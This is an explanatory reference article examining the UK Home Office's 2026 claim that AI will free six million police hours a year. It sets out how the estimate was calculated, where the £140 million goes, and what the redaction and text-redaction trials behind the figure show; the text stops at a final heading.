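# The claim that AI will free six million UK police hours a year, equal to 3,000 officers

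## The January 2026 police technology plan and what it promised

In January 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, announced that artificial intelligence would free six million hours of police time a year, the work of 3,000 full-time people. It also announced a three-year technology plan, costing about £140 million, and a new national body to lead it. The six million figure appeared in *From Local to National* (2026), a white paper (a government policy document that often precedes legislation), which Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood presented to Parliament on 26 January.

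Technology is a small part of that document. Mahmood also proposed to merge police forces, set up a National Police Service for terrorism, organised crime and other national work, and abolish the elected commissioners who oversee the forces. The six million hours appear in one sentence, with a footnote in which officials call the estimate a "rough approximation of magnitude". In her opening statement to the Commons that day, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Police Reform White Paper* (2026), Mahmood gave the cost of the AI programme but not the hours. The Home Office's press release, *White paper sets out reforms to policing*, gave the figure as "up to 6 million hours back to the frontline every year".

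The Home Office's estimate covers England and Wales, but not Scotland or Northern Ireland, which have their own police services. *Police to use AI chatbot to handle non-emergency calls*, a GB News report (McDonald, 2026), soon applied the saving to "officers across Britain".

### Who controls police time

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, a structure that dates from the 1960s. A chief constable runs each force and is operationally independent, so ministers do not tell the chief whom to investigate or where to post officers. A police and crime commissioner, or in some places a mayor, holds the chief to account on behalf of local voters. Nobody commands all 43 forces, and the Home Office says a national decision needs agreement among 86 people, the chiefs and the commissioners. The department complains that forces have solved the same problems separately and bought computer systems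 that cannot share information.

Chief constables also decide whether to use AI. In *Police* (2026), a written parliamentary answer, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, described buying and adopting such tools as "operational matters for Chief Constables". Chiefs have paid for most police AI so far out of their core budgets, according to the Home Office's June factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Since the 2024 election, the department has added a little over £50 million in direct grants. It makes such grants mainly under section 57 of the Police Act 1996, which lets the Home Secretary fund organisations, facilities and services that promote police efficiency. The section does not oblige a chief constable to use a tool or to send the officer who used it out on patrol afterwards.

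The Home Office can still influence police forces through funding. Mahmood told the Commons that an earlier grant, which rewarded forces for keeping up their total number of officers, had left 12,000 of them in support roles, including some 250 in human resources. She intends to replace it with money reserved for neighbourhood policing. This is both encouraging and worrying for the AI plan, because chiefs do respond to conditions on funding but may meet them without achieving their purpose. The government also wants the National Police Service to have the power to set mandatory technology standards, but until that body exists, the Home Office must rely on persuasion and subsidies.

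### Where the £140 million goes

The total is £141 million, which ministers usually round to £140 million. It consists of £115 million over three years for what the department calls AI and automation, and £26 million for a national facial recognition system.

The Home Office lists five uses for the £115 million besides the new national body. The money pays for:

- software that helps to redact audio and video;
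- robotic process automation, meaning software that carries out fixed, rule-based computer tasks such as copying data between systems;
- AI that transcribes and sorts calls to 101, the police non-emergency number;
- 40 more live facial recognition units, which scan passing faces and compare them with a list of wanted people;
- a stronger national team to coordinate those units.

PoliceAI is the national centre for AI in policing. The January white paper spelled it "Police.AI", but the government had dropped the full stop by the launch in June. Its share is at least £75 million over the three years, according to *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Jones's speech opening the centre.

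The Home Office has not published a full split of the rest, but its documents allow a rough one. The white paper gives £11.6 million for live facial recognition and its coordination. If that sum is part of the £115 million, as the factsheet implies, no more than about £28 million remains for redaction, process automation and call handling combined (this reference's calculation, not the Home Office's). Facial recognition of both kinds takes about £38 million, more than a quarter of the whole package (also this reference's calculation). The government argues for facial recognition on the basis of arrests, and hardly at all on the basis of reduced paperwork. So a good part of the £140 million does not directly save office time, which matters because officials derived their estimate of the hours freed from the amount of spending.

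The plan is small next to the police budget. Forces were due to receive up to £18.3 billion in 2026-27. Spread evenly, £141 million over three years is £47 million a year, or about a quarter of one per cent of that budget (a calculation made for this reference). A saving equal to 3,000 full-time workers would be a very large return on that spending. Cheap software can sometimes produce such returns, since a force pays for a licence once and hundreds of people use it, but the size of the claimed return is a reason to examine closely how the department arrived at it.

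### What PoliceAI is for

PoliceAI began work in April 2026 and launched formally on 10 June under an interim director, Alex Murray, who was previously the lead on AI for the National Police Chiefs' Council. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, hosts it until it can move into the National Police Service. Its laboratory tests commercial and open-source models on police work, adjusts them and publishes guidance on how to prompt them. Its "enablement" team helps forces adopt the tools that pass, partly by subsidising licences, training and set-up costs. A third team handles strategy and keeps a public register of the AI that forces use.

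It is sensible to do this once, nationally, because most police AI products rest on the same few underlying models, and 43 forces checking the same model for accuracy and bias would waste a good deal of effort. But the centre's limits matter as much to whether the six million hours are freed. PoliceAI will not run the models that officers use from day to day or make decisions on their output. The Home Office expects most forces to run the models themselves or through other national services. PoliceAI can make a tool cheaper to start with and safer to trust, but each chief constable decides whether to use it.

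### What the time-saving tools do

Under the white paper, PoliceAI was to concentrate in its first year on disclosure, CCTV analysis, case files, crime recording and classification, and transcribing and translating documents. Redaction has its own funding stream, which began earlier.

Redaction means hiding personal or sensitive details in documents, audio or video before the files go to prosecutors or the defence. Without software, an officer blurs each bystander's face and mutes each address in body-camera footage by hand. Redaction software finds faces, number plates or spoken names and suggests edits, which the officer checks. The Home Office expects this one tool to free a million hours a year if all 43 forces use it.

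Disclosure is the duty to review and list the material gathered in an investigation and to give the defence whatever may help its case. At present, officers write a summary of every file that could be relevant. *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a Home Office press release from July, says the average fraud case contains over four million documents. The new tools would sort the files and draft the summaries. The Home Office has agreed to legislate so that police can use AI in this way, so some of the promised time also depends on Parliament passing that legislation.

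Case file assistants help officers assemble and summarise the evidence they send to the Crown Prosecution Service for a charging decision. CCTV tools search footage for a person, a vehicle or an event, so an investigator can watch the minutes likely to be relevant instead of the whole recording. Jones's favourite example is a kidnapping case in which police went through 800 hours of video in three hours and obtained an early guilty plea.

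Classification tools suggest which offence the force should record from the account of an incident. The Home Office minister Katz (2026) explained in a letter to a fellow peer that transcription tools turn interviews and recordings into text for the case file. Translation tools do the same for material in other languages, such as phone messages in Romanian.

By June the schedule had changed. The factsheet still schedules case files, disclosure, crime data and CCTV for the first year, but it lists transcription and translation only as pilots, "for wider rollout in future years". Jones also announced that up to ten forces would try tools for sorting, disclosing and summarising digital evidence during 2026-27, before a national rollout in 2027. These dates are hard to reconcile with the white paper, which gives the figure of six million hours directly after its list of first-year tasks.

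### One figure, several promises

Ministers and officials have repeated the six million hours figure at least five times since January, seldom in the same words. The launch notice of 10 June exists in two versions. The one on the government's website, the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, quotes Jones on "the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers", with no total of hours and no date for reaching it. A copy on the website of Neighbourhood Watch, the crime-prevention charity, gives both the total and the date. The next day Jones gave another version in *Neighbourhood Policing* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to an MP who had asked how technology would help the government reach its target of 13,000 additional neighbourhood police.

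| Source, 2026 | Wording of the saving | Equivalent | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office white paper, 26 January | "6 million policing hours each year" | 3,000 FTE | PoliceAI's first-year priorities |
| Home Office press release, 26 January | "up to 6 million hours back to the frontline every year" | 3,000 police officers | PoliceAI |
| Jones, launch speech, 10 June | "at least 6 million hours of police time by the end of 2028" | 3,000 full-time officers | The government's programme in general |
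| Neighbourhood Watch copy of the launch notice, June | "6 million hours of police time per year by 2028" | 3,000 extra officers | AI adoption |
| Jones, written answer, 11 June | "6 million hours of police time per year", by 2028-29 | 3,000 extra officers | AI adoption |
| Home Office press release, 14 July | "6 million hours of police time per year by 2028" | 3,000 extra officers | PoliceAI and its £75 million |

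"Up to" sets only a maximum, so a government that freed one million hours would not have broken its word, whereas "at least" commits it to a minimum. The government used both phrases, less than five months apart, and no published evidence from the months between explains the change. McDonald's GB News report kept "up to" but left out "every year" in the line that gave the figure. *Police.AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, also says "up to 6 million hours".

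Jones's speech also omitted "per year", most likely by accident. She said in her next sentence that the six million hours equalled 3,000 full-time officers, which is true only of an annual figure, and her written answer a day later restored the phrase. But a future minister who wanted an easier target could quote the speech accurately and treat six million hours as a running total to be reached by the end of 2028. Counted over the 33 months from April 2026, when PoliceAI began work, that total would need only about 2.2 million hours a year, the work of roughly 1,100 officers at the Home Office's own conversion rate (calculations made for this reference).

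The deadline is now either 2028 or the financial year 2028-29, which ends in March 2029. Read strictly, the written answer allows up to three months more than the speech. It also places the full saving in the last of the three years of funding. None of the six versions includes an interim target for 2026 or 2027.

Civilian staff in police forces do much of the transcribing, recording and file-building that AI might shorten. The white paper's "policing hours" covers both staff and officers, and so does its "3,000 FTE", or full-time equivalent, which measures one full-time worker's hours in a year, whatever the worker's job. The press release of the same day changed the 3,000 FTE to 3,000 police officers, and by June the figure was 3,000 "extra" officers. The trade magazine Police Professional also described the hours as officers' hours, in the headline *Government says PoliceAI could save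 6 million officer hours a year*. Saving a civilian typist an hour on an interview is a real gain to the force, but the typist cannot use that hour to make arrests.

The word "frontline" adds a further claim. Software can save "police time" by reducing the work in a task, but it can't determine whether the person then goes "back to the frontline", which the press release equated with "more police on the streets". None of the six versions commits the government to recruiting anyone. The 3,000 figure is also separate from the 3,000 additional neighbourhood officers whom ministers say they have already put in place, though both appear in the same launch notice.

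The differences in the last column of the table affect the total number of hours saved. If all six million hours come from PoliceAI and its £75 million, then the one million hours the Home Office expects to save through redaction, which has separate funding, should be extra. If the six million come from "AI adoption" in general, they already include the redaction savings. The Home Office has described the figure both ways without saying which it means.

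### The figure since the change of prime minister

The 14 July press release on disclosure appears to be the last official document to repeat the claim. Later that month Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that within days he scrapped one of Starmer's technology projects, the national digital identity scheme. Police reform continued, however. Jones was still policing minister in August, and Mahmood was still Home Secretary on 18 November, when she announced about 200 new local commands in the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026).

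Jones has continued to promote police AI, using different figures. In the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, published on 18 August, she presented a system that redirects misdirected 101 calls to councils, the health service and other agencies before they reach a police call handler. The department expects the system to save forces up to £8.5 million a year from an investment of £1.4 million. The announcement does not mention the six million hours, but this is weak evidence of a retreat from that figure, because the announcement concerned one product and pounds are a natural measure of its savings.

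No minister appears to have withdrawn or revised the estimate, so it remains government policy, though the Burnham government does not seem to have restated it. Parliament may make the government address it. On 25 November the Commons Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Home Office, opened an inquiry into police technology, announced in its *New inquiry* (2026). The committee wants to know whether new tools are "delivering the intended benefits", and its chair, Karen Bradley, said the promised benefits of innovation "are not so easily achieved". It is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027.

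### What has to be true

Since June, ministers have most often used the annual version of the claim, which is that AI will free six million police hours a year by 2028, the equivalent of 3,000 officers. It is true only if five conditions are met.

1. The hours-per-pound ratio behind the estimate, which is the hours saved in earlier police AI projects divided by the money spent on them, must apply to the new spending as well.
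2. The trials that produced the ratio must have measured time that people really saved, and not only what users of the tools believed they had saved.
3. Savings from a few tasks, mainly redacting and sorting files, must carry over to disclosure, CCTV and the rest, and from the forces that tried the tools first to all 43.
4. The net saving, after staff have checked and corrected the output and learned to use the software, must stay close to the gross saving on the task itself.
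5. The freed hours must come in usable amounts, and chief constables must redeploy them to other police work, for them to be worth 3,000 officers to the public.

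## How the Home Office calculated six million hours

Home Office officials explained their method in footnote 76 of the white paper. They estimated how many hours earlier police AI projects had saved per pound spent, averaged those figures, and multiplied the average by the spending the government was announcing to get the yearly saving.

The average came from "existing AI pilots and deployments across police forces", mainly projects for redacting files or triaging them (sorting through a mass of material to find the part that matters). Officials multiplied this average by the budget. They could instead have added up the hours that forces spend on disclosure, CCTV and crime recording, and estimated how much of each task software might take over. Under the method they used, doubling the budget would have raised the estimate to twelve million hours, whether or not the police had that much suitable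 paperwork.

The officials gave two reasons why the benefits are hard to forecast. First, chief constables are operationally independent and can decide how to use the people AI frees. Second, each force has "a different baseline position", so a force that already owns good software has less to gain than one whose officers still blur faces by hand. The officials therefore told readers to treat the estimate as "a rough approximation of magnitude".

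Both difficulties are real, but only the baseline affects the number of hours saved, because a chief decides where to send an officer after the software has freed the hour. The officials did not mention that the trials might have overstated the savings, or that checking the output might use up much of the time gained, though either would directly reduce the total. They also gave no range, so a "rough approximation of magnitude" might mean between four and eight million hours, or between one and twenty million, and a chief constable would plan very differently for each.

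### The missing inputs

Repeating the calculation would require the ratio, the list of projects behind it, the weight officials gave each project, and the spending total they used. None of these appears in the white paper or in the later ministerial answers, speeches and press releases that repeat the figure.

In February an MP came close to asking how the figure was calculated, with a question about which AI tools the government would roll out. Jones answered on 10 February that the department was still investigating "specific use cases and tools", but that it expected them to save "around six million" hours a year. The department therefore had a total before it had chosen the tools, as one would expect if the estimate began with the budget. Six days earlier Katz (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, had told peers about the £115 million and the expected savings from redaction, but had not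 mentioned the six million hours. The Home Office factsheet of June explains the funding at length and also omits the six million hours.

Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money in government, wrote to the Home Office after the white paper to ask for more detail on the reforms, according to the committee's *Transparent police finances and performance must replace govt's 'light touch' oversight*. The Home Office sent the committee a letter about the white paper on 4 March (Home Office, 2026) and another about police productivity on 30 July (Home Office, 2026). The committee is well placed to ask how the department calculated the six million hours.

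The Home Office also has newer evidence. *Police Audio Visual Multi-Media (AVMM) Redaction Funding*, its notice for this year's redaction grants, invited forces to a session on 2 June about the benefits of projects completed in 2025-26. The white paper came out two months before that financial year ended, so it cannot have drawn on a full year's results from those projects. The department should now be able to update the ratio.

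### Working backwards from the answer

The ratio is missing, but the result of six million hours is public, so each possible spending total implies a ratio. The footnote's "level of spending announced" most naturally means £115 million, because the white paper gives that sum for AI and automation four paragraphs earlier. Mahmood made the same connection when she answered questions in the Commons on 23 March, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Police efficiency technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council also made it in its press release *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*.

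Others have set the six million hours against different funding totals. The Independent's *AI and facial recognition to be rolled out* used £140 million, as did Horton (2026) in *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing*. In July the Home Office itself used PoliceAI's £75 million.

The cost per hour also depends on the period used, because the hours recur every year but the money covers three years. Dividing the whole sum by one year's hours treats the money as a single payment for a permanent saving. Dividing an average year's spending by one year's hours assumes the saving would stop when the payments did. The table shows both results. All its figures are this reference's calculations, not the Home Office's.

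| Spending total over three years | Cost per yearly hour, using the whole sum | Hours per pound, using the whole sum | Cost per yearly hour, using one year's average | Hours per pound, using one year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £75m (£25m a year) | £12.50 | 0.080 | £4.17 | 0.240 |
| £115m (£38.3m a year) | £19.17 | 0.052 | £6.39 | 0.157 |
| £141m (£47m a year) | £23.50 | 0.043 | £7.83 | 0.128 |

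The largest ratio in the table is more than five times the smallest, but all six are consistent with what the Home Office has published, and none is absurd. At £6.39, an hour of police time would cost well under the adult minimum wage, but the claim in the white paper about robotic process automation is bolder: it says the technology can do the work of ten officers for the cost of one. If the saving lasts five years, £19.17 comes to under £4 for each hour.

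In an earlier bid, NPCC's *Better investing in science and technology would free up 15 million hours*, police chiefs asked for about £220 million a year over three years to scale up technology that forces had already tried. One year's spending works out at about £14.70 for each hour freed per year (this reference's calculation). On the same basis, the white paper's £115 million would free more than twice as many hours per pound. The chiefs were bidding for money, so they had no reason to understate the return. But their bid covered science and technology in general, and some of that equipment may cost more than office software.

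The July pairing is the hardest to defend. If officials reached six million hours by multiplying £115 million by a ratio of hours saved per pound, the same ratio gives only 3.9 million hours for PoliceAI's £75 million (again this reference's calculation). The government now attributes the full saving to the smaller budget without explaining why each pound should free about 50% more time.

### Money that does not save paperwork

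Applying the officials' ratio to facial recognition is odd, because they took it mainly from software that redacts and sorts files. If they multiplied it by £115 million, about 600,000 of the six million hours come from the £11.6 million for camera vans and their coordination, assuming the £115 million includes that money. If they used £141 million, both kinds of facial recognition together account for 1.6 million hours, more than the Home Office expects from redaction in all 43 forces. The 600,000 and 1.6 million figures are this reference's calculations.

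Facial recognition may spare officers some time looking for wanted people, but the resulting arrests create more work. Jones said in June that police in her own constituency usually catch eight to ten "fairly serious criminals" in a two-hour deployment. Officers must then interview each one and prepare a case file. These arrests are a good reason to buy a facial recognition van, but they don't justify assuming that it saves as many hours per pound as software that blurs number plates.

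Officials may have excluded the vans before multiplying, which would leave £103.4 million, or £17.23 for each hour freed per year instead of £19.17 (this reference's calculation). Whether they included the vans therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the estimate holds up.

A larger doubt is that the ratio came from projects that gave officers software, but officials appear to have applied it to a budget that also has to set up an institution. PoliceAI's £75 million has to pay for its laboratory, its register and a national hub on criminals' use of AI, as well as tools for officers, including some for triage. The government is also putting £16.5 million into call handling and other contact with the public. If that money comes out of the £115 million too, only about £12 million remains for the separate redaction and process automation programmes (this reference's calculation).

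Central testing could still be efficient, but the earlier projects cannot show how large that benefit will be, because no such laboratory existed when they ran.

### A check against the redaction programme

The Home Office has published both a national saving and a grant budget for only one tool, audio-visual redaction, so that tool can be used for a rough test of the method. The check below is this report's own.

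The white paper puts the saving from redaction software at 11,000 officer days a month, or 990,000 hours a year at 7.5 hours a day. This is a modelled figure that assumes the software cuts redaction time by 60%. The grant programme is capped at £3 million for 2026-27 and supported 26 forces the year before. If it costs £3 million a year to provide the software to 26 forces, and those forces do 26/43 of the country's redaction, they would save about 599,000 hours a year, or 0.20 hours per pound. At that rate, an average year's share of the £115 million would save 7.6 million hours, and the whole sum would save 22.9 million.

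The £3 million is uncertain, so the table also includes an assumed cost of £4.5 million for 27 forces. It also varies the time saving. In a reply to a freedom of information request, Devon & Cornwall Police (2026) said the national redaction programme expects savings of 30% to 60%, so the white paper's figure is at the top of the range.

| Assumed cost and forces | Assumed cut in redaction time | Hours per pound | Multiplied by £38.3m (one year) | Multiplied by £115m (three years) |
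|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3m, 26 forces | 60% | 0.20 | 7.6 million | 22.9 million |
| £4.5m, 27 forces | 60% | 0.14 | 5.3 million | 15.9 million |
| £3m, 26 forces | 30% | 0.10 | 3.8 million | 11.5 million |
| £4.5m, 27 forces | 30% | 0.07 | 2.6 million | 7.9 million |

With the Home Office's own 60% figure, one year's spending gives close to six million hours, while three years' spending gives far too many. This suggests that officials may have multiplied a ratio of about 0.16 by the average annual budget. If so, their estimate treats AI as an annual cost to the police, and the saving would last only as long as the funding. But this inference could easily be wrong. In the last row of the table, which assumes a higher cost and a smaller time saving, the whole £115 million also gives a figure not far from six million.

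The check does not prove what officials did. Forces differ greatly in size, so 26 of them could do much more or much less than 60% of the country's redaction. The grant excludes what forces spend on staff time and any money of their own they add, and part of the £3 million may go to other work. The 990,000 hours come from a model, and nobody has yet observed a saving on that scale. The official ratio also drew on triage projects, whose costs and savings the Home Office has not published.

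The check does show that someone could easily get a figure of about six million hours from the department's public numbers without manipulating them. Halving one assumption would reduce the figure to three million.

### Average and marginal returns

The method assumes that the next pound will save as much time as the average pound did before. In economic terms, it assumes that the marginal return (the time saved by an additional pound) equals the average return (total time saved divided by total spending). Forces tend to try AI first on tedious tasks where the software already works, so later spending often has to go to harder tasks.

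Forces may, for example, have already made the easy savings from text redaction. Jones (2025) told an MP in *Crown Prosecution Service*, a written answer from October of that year, that most forces had adopted automated text redaction or were planning to. She described audio-visual redaction as a remaining "challenge" because it needs more complex models and the market is less mature. If the official ratio includes early text projects, it includes savings that most forces cannot make again.

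The amount of redaction work also limits how many hours a tool can save, but a formula that multiplies hours by pounds has no such limit. If a 60% cut frees 990,000 hours, the audio-visual redaction covered by that estimate takes about 1.65 million hours a year (this reference's calculation). A tool that needed no human help would therefore free little more than a quarter of the six million hours, however much was spent on it. The estimate leaves out text, as well as files that never reach prosecutors, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

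Returns on software can also rise as more forces adopt it. The first force to use a tool pays to test it, write the training and negotiate with the supplier, and later forces can copy much of that work. PoliceAI exists partly to help them do so. The tools are also improving, so a ratio from projects that began in 2024 may be too low for products that forces buy in 2028. The marginal return could therefore be above or below the average, but officials assumed the two were equal and gave no reason.

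### One-off and yearly costs

Setting up a tool and training people to use it are mostly one-off costs, while licences, computing and support recur. An hours-per-pound ratio changes a good deal with how one treats them. Suppose a force spends £100,000 to set up a tool and £50,000 a year to run it, and saves 10,000 hours a year. In the first year the tool saves 0.067 hours per pound. Over three years it saves 0.12, nearly twice as much, although nothing about the tool has changed. And if a government grant covers the set-up and an analyst counts only the grant, the ratio for the first year is 0.10. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

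There is a serious risk that the calculation omits costs that forces pay, since they have paid for most police AI themselves. The redaction grant covers only costs incurred by 31 March 2027, and it requires forces to set up arrangements that they can maintain afterwards. The Home Office also wants process automation to be "self-sustaining" in every force by the end of this Parliament. If officials divided hours by Home Office grants alone, they overstated the hours freed per pound of total spending.

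The public could reasonably understand "£140 million frees six million hours a year" to mean that the savings will continue. That depends on whether chief constables renew the licences after 2028-29. Pay takes up 77% of police funding and leaves forces little room to invest in technology, according to Police Professional's *Meeting policing commitments will require 'significant savings and productivity improvements', says NAO*.

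### Which projects went into the average

An average of "existing" pilots and deployments will be too high if it leaves out abandoned projects. These are harder to count than successful ones, because forces have every reason to report saving thousands of hours but may never work out a figure for a tool they drop after two months. The officials did not say whether they had looked for abandoned projects.

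In a reply dated 31 July, Devon & Cornwall Police said it was trialling a redaction product with about 100 officers and staff across its own force and neighbouring Dorset. It had only limited early results on how many hours AI redaction had saved, and no estimate for the whole force. If other forces are in the same position, the national ratio may be based on a small number of projects.

Forces may also have measured their savings in different ways. Three months before the white paper, *Police productivity* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the Home Office had no agreed definition of productivity and no standard method for measuring it, according to the same Police Professional article.

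Officials then had to combine the projects, and the result depends heavily on how they did it. Suppose a small project costs £10,000 and saves 10,000 hours, a ratio of 1.0 hours per pound, while a large one costs £1 million and saves 50,000 hours, a ratio of 0.05. The simple average of the two ratios is 0.525. Dividing the total hours by the total cost gives 0.059, about a ninth as large. The second calculation is the right one for forecasting what a large budget will buy, unless the money is likely to go to many small projects like the first. The footnote refers only to an "estimated average".

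The choice of which costs to count can distort the figures for a single project just as badly. The white paper credits one transcription tool, part of a national programme against organised exploitation, with saving over 33,000 investigator hours to date, but doesn't give the tool's cost. In May 2026 the government put a further £9.3 million into the programme. Dividing that by 33,000 hours gives about £280 an hour (this reference's calculation), which is unfair to the tool because the new money also pays for other tools and future work. Dividing only the licence fee by the hours might make the tool look very cheap.

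Triage also makes the hours saved harder to count. Software that searches 800 hours of CCTV in three hours saves 797 hours only if officers would otherwise have watched all the footage. Without the software, they might have watched only the 50 hours that seemed most promising. The police chiefs' release in January said that AI would "do more than 6m hours of work a year". That differs from freeing six million hours, because some of that work would never have taken up anybody's time. The extra searching may be very valuable, and may catch a kidnapper, but it doesn't free officers for other work.

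### The case for the estimate

The method was reasonable for an early planning figure. In January PoliceAI did not exist and officials had not chosen its tools, so they could not have built a credible estimate task by task. Instead, they drew on some experience of what police AI cost and seemed to save. Governments often have to decide whether a programme is worth starting before they know its contents, and for that decision it may be enough to know that the likely saving is in the millions of hours rather than thousands.

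Officials disclosed the form of the calculation and the kinds of project behind it, and warned readers not to treat the result as precise. Many government claims about technology are published with less explanation. The estimate leaves out benefits not measured in hours, such as an earlier guilty plea or a lead that no human would have found.

All this supports using the figure to choose between a £10 million budget and a £100 million one, but not to promise "at least" six million hours by a given date. By June ministers had turned the estimate into a target without publishing any further work on it, although the department by then had a year of redaction projects to learn from.

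### Published criticism

Few people have examined the calculation in public, and most published criticism concerns other matters. RUSI researchers Elijah Glantz and Pia Hüsch come closest in the institute's commentary on the new centre, but they do not test the six million figure. They object to treating AI mainly as a way to save hours, and warn of "cost-savings tunnel-vision" that would neglect what AI might let the police do for the first time.

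Their other warning, about national police technology projects that run late and over budget, is more relevant to an estimate that multiplies hours by pounds. Their example is the replacement for the Police National Computer, the main shared police database. It was due in 2020, and by 2021 its cost to the Home Office had risen by 68%, to £1.1 billion. If the AI programme went over budget by the same proportion and the government did not add money, the six million hours would fall to about 3.6 million (this reference's calculation). This is a pessimistic case, because a £115 million programme of mostly commercial software is much easier to deliver than a replacement for a database from 1974.

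Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reported the hours as something the Home Office "claims". The critics it quoted, Ruth Ehrlich of the campaign group Liberty and the Conservative MP David Davis, were concerned about surveillance and wrongful identification. In July, Kreseda Smith, a rural criminologist at Harper Adams University, accepted that six million hours might be saved and asked whether rural areas would get any of them (Smith, in *Police Reform*). IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* wrongly attributes the figure to internal estimates of how much time police spend on administration. Those estimates would have been a better basis than the method in footnote 76.

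The calculation has drawn little criticism, and the Home Office does not appear to have answered any of it. In March, for example, an MP asked Mahmood how technology would make the police more efficient. She cited the £115 million and the six million hours in one sentence, and the MP's follow-up question was about facial recognition.

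## The police trials behind the estimate

The projects most likely to be behind the hours-per-pound ratio are those ministers cite when arguing that AI saves police time. Police forces and government bodies have published accounts of most of these projects, of very uneven quality. For video redaction, reviewers compared two ways of working on the same footage. For evidence search, a police trial compared a few hours of computing with 81 years of reading that no force would have paid for. None of the accounts describes a test in which some officers used a tool on live cases while similar officers worked without it.

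### Redacting audio and video

The figures for audio-visual redaction come from the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that brings in outside companies to work on public-safety technology. The unit began by reviewing the market. According to its *Helping police redact sensitive information in media files* (2024), suppliers then tested a shortlist of products on synthetic data provided by Surrey Police, and six candidates demonstrated live redaction to senior officials and police. The unit's account of the exercise gives no estimate of the time officers would save.

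For the unit's second review, reviewers interviewed teams from 16 forces, went through the redaction process with them and assessed how long files took, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing* (2025). Officers took an average of nine hours to redact about 60 minutes of video. The reviewers also arranged demonstrations of six commercial products and compared their speed and accuracy. They concluded that automated tools could cut redaction time by up to 60%.

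The UK government explained the 60% in footnote 77 of the white paper. Reviewers benchmarked current practice in "several forces", then compared it with redacting the same footage using better tools and a more efficient process. Using the same footage strengthens the comparison, because a minute of body-worn video from a crowded pub takes far longer to redact than a minute from an empty street, and using different clips could have badly skewed the result.

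Neither the footnote nor the unit's summary gives the number of clips or the number of people who redacted them. Anyone who redacted the same clip twice would have been faster the second time with any software, because they already knew where the faces were. It is also unclear whether the timing included the officer's final check.

To get a national total, the reviewers used data on investigations in which police sent a file to the Crown Prosecution Service for a charging decision. Their figure of 11,000 officer days a month gives the 990,000 hours a year (11,000 × 7.5 × 12) and the implied workload of 1.65 million hours (990,000 ÷ 0.6).

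If each hour of video takes nine hours of work, that workload would mean about 183,000 hours of footage a year, or roughly 12 hours a day in an average force (this reference's calculations). That is a believable amount for a force whose officers wear cameras, so the estimate does not seem to depend on an inflated workload.

The reviewers left out files that never reached prosecutors, but including them would not change the total much. The National Audit Office quotes an estimate from the Policing Productivity Review, a study led by police chiefs, that officers spent 210,000 hours in 2022-23 redacting material for cases that ended without a charge. That figure includes some cases that did reach prosecutors and some material that was text. Even if none of those hours were in the reviewers' total, a 60% cut would add only 126,000 hours to the saving (this reference's calculation).

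The percentage is a bigger problem for the estimate than the workload. "Up to 60%" describes the best result, but the national total is only right if 60% is the average. Katz was more careful than most when he wrote to peers that the tools cut redaction time "sometimes by up to 60%". Devon & Cornwall Police gave 30% as the bottom of the national programme's range. At that rate the saving would be 495,000 hours a year, and at the midpoint of 45% it would be about 743,000 (this reference's calculations). The 990,000-hour total therefore depends on every force adopting the software and getting the best result from it. When the Home Office repeated the figure in June, it mentioned only the condition about adoption.

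### What the 60% includes

The reviewers' faster method combined new software with a better-organised process, and the published figure does not separate their effects. The Accelerated Capability Environment also said that clearer and more consistent rules on what to redact in each case would add to the savings. An officer who blurs every face in an hour of video when the prosecutor needs only ten minutes of it wastes most of the effort, whatever software the force uses.

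As a hypothetical example, suppose better rules and procedures alone cut the nine hours by a quarter, to 6.75 hours. The software would then have to remove 47% of the remaining work to bring the total down to 3.6 hours, the full 60% saving. A force that bought the software but kept its old procedures would save only 47%. If every force did the same, the national saving would be 770,000 hours instead of 990,000.

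A force could also save hours without buying anything, by improving its procedures. For example, police spent 210,000 hours on cases that ended without a charge. They could avoid much of that work, without AI, if prosecutors accepted unredacted files until they had decided to charge someone.

If officials counted the whole 60% as a return on software spending, they credited the software with the effects of reorganisation, which also requires training and managers' time. The ratio would then overstate what a further pound of software spending can achieve in a force that does not reorganise.

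Local forces have little experience with redaction software so far. Devon & Cornwall and Dorset planned to review their trial of Secure Redact in July and September 2026 before deciding whether to extend it. Avon and Somerset stopped using the same product on 31 March 2026, according to *Use of AI Technologies*, the force's reply to a freedom of information request. The force gave no reason, and it may simply have found a better tool.

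### Redacting text in Bedfordshire

Text redaction is older and easier, and Bedfordshire Police have published one of the fuller accounts of it, in the College of Policing's *Auto-redaction of text for transfer to the Crown Prosecution Service* (2023). In May 2023 the force tested the product it already used and two new ones on more than 200 documents, and marked the results against strict criteria. The winner, DocDefender, was the fastest and was 92% accurate at finding sensitive information. The force began using it in June.

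This was a sensible way to choose a product, but it could not show how many hours the winner would save, because the force compared the software only with other software and not with an officer working by hand. The force instead forecast that the product would save 9,525.6 hours of police and staff time a year once "fully embedded". The decimal point suggests that someone multiplied several assumptions together. At the 1,800 hours per person a year implied by the Home Office's redaction figures, the forecast saving equals the work of about five full-time people (this reference's calculation).

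The force offered three anecdotes as evidence from live use. A detective constable redacted a 578-page phone download in 20 minutes, which would previously have taken a couple of days. Another redacted 806 pages in about an hour, after spending his whole previous shift on half of them. A field intelligence officer finished a large spreadsheet in 30 minutes instead of four hours.

The 806-page document is the most persuasive of these examples, because the same officer tried both methods on it. But an hour for 806 pages is about 4.5 seconds a page, and 20 minutes for 578 pages is about two seconds a page (this reference's calculations). Nobody can read a page in two seconds, so either the officers checked very little of the software's work or the times leave out the checking. The force says the product is not meant to remove people from the process. The figures are therefore at best gross savings,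 before subtracting the time that proper checking would take, and officers chose to report them because they were striking.

### Transcription and "opportunity savings"

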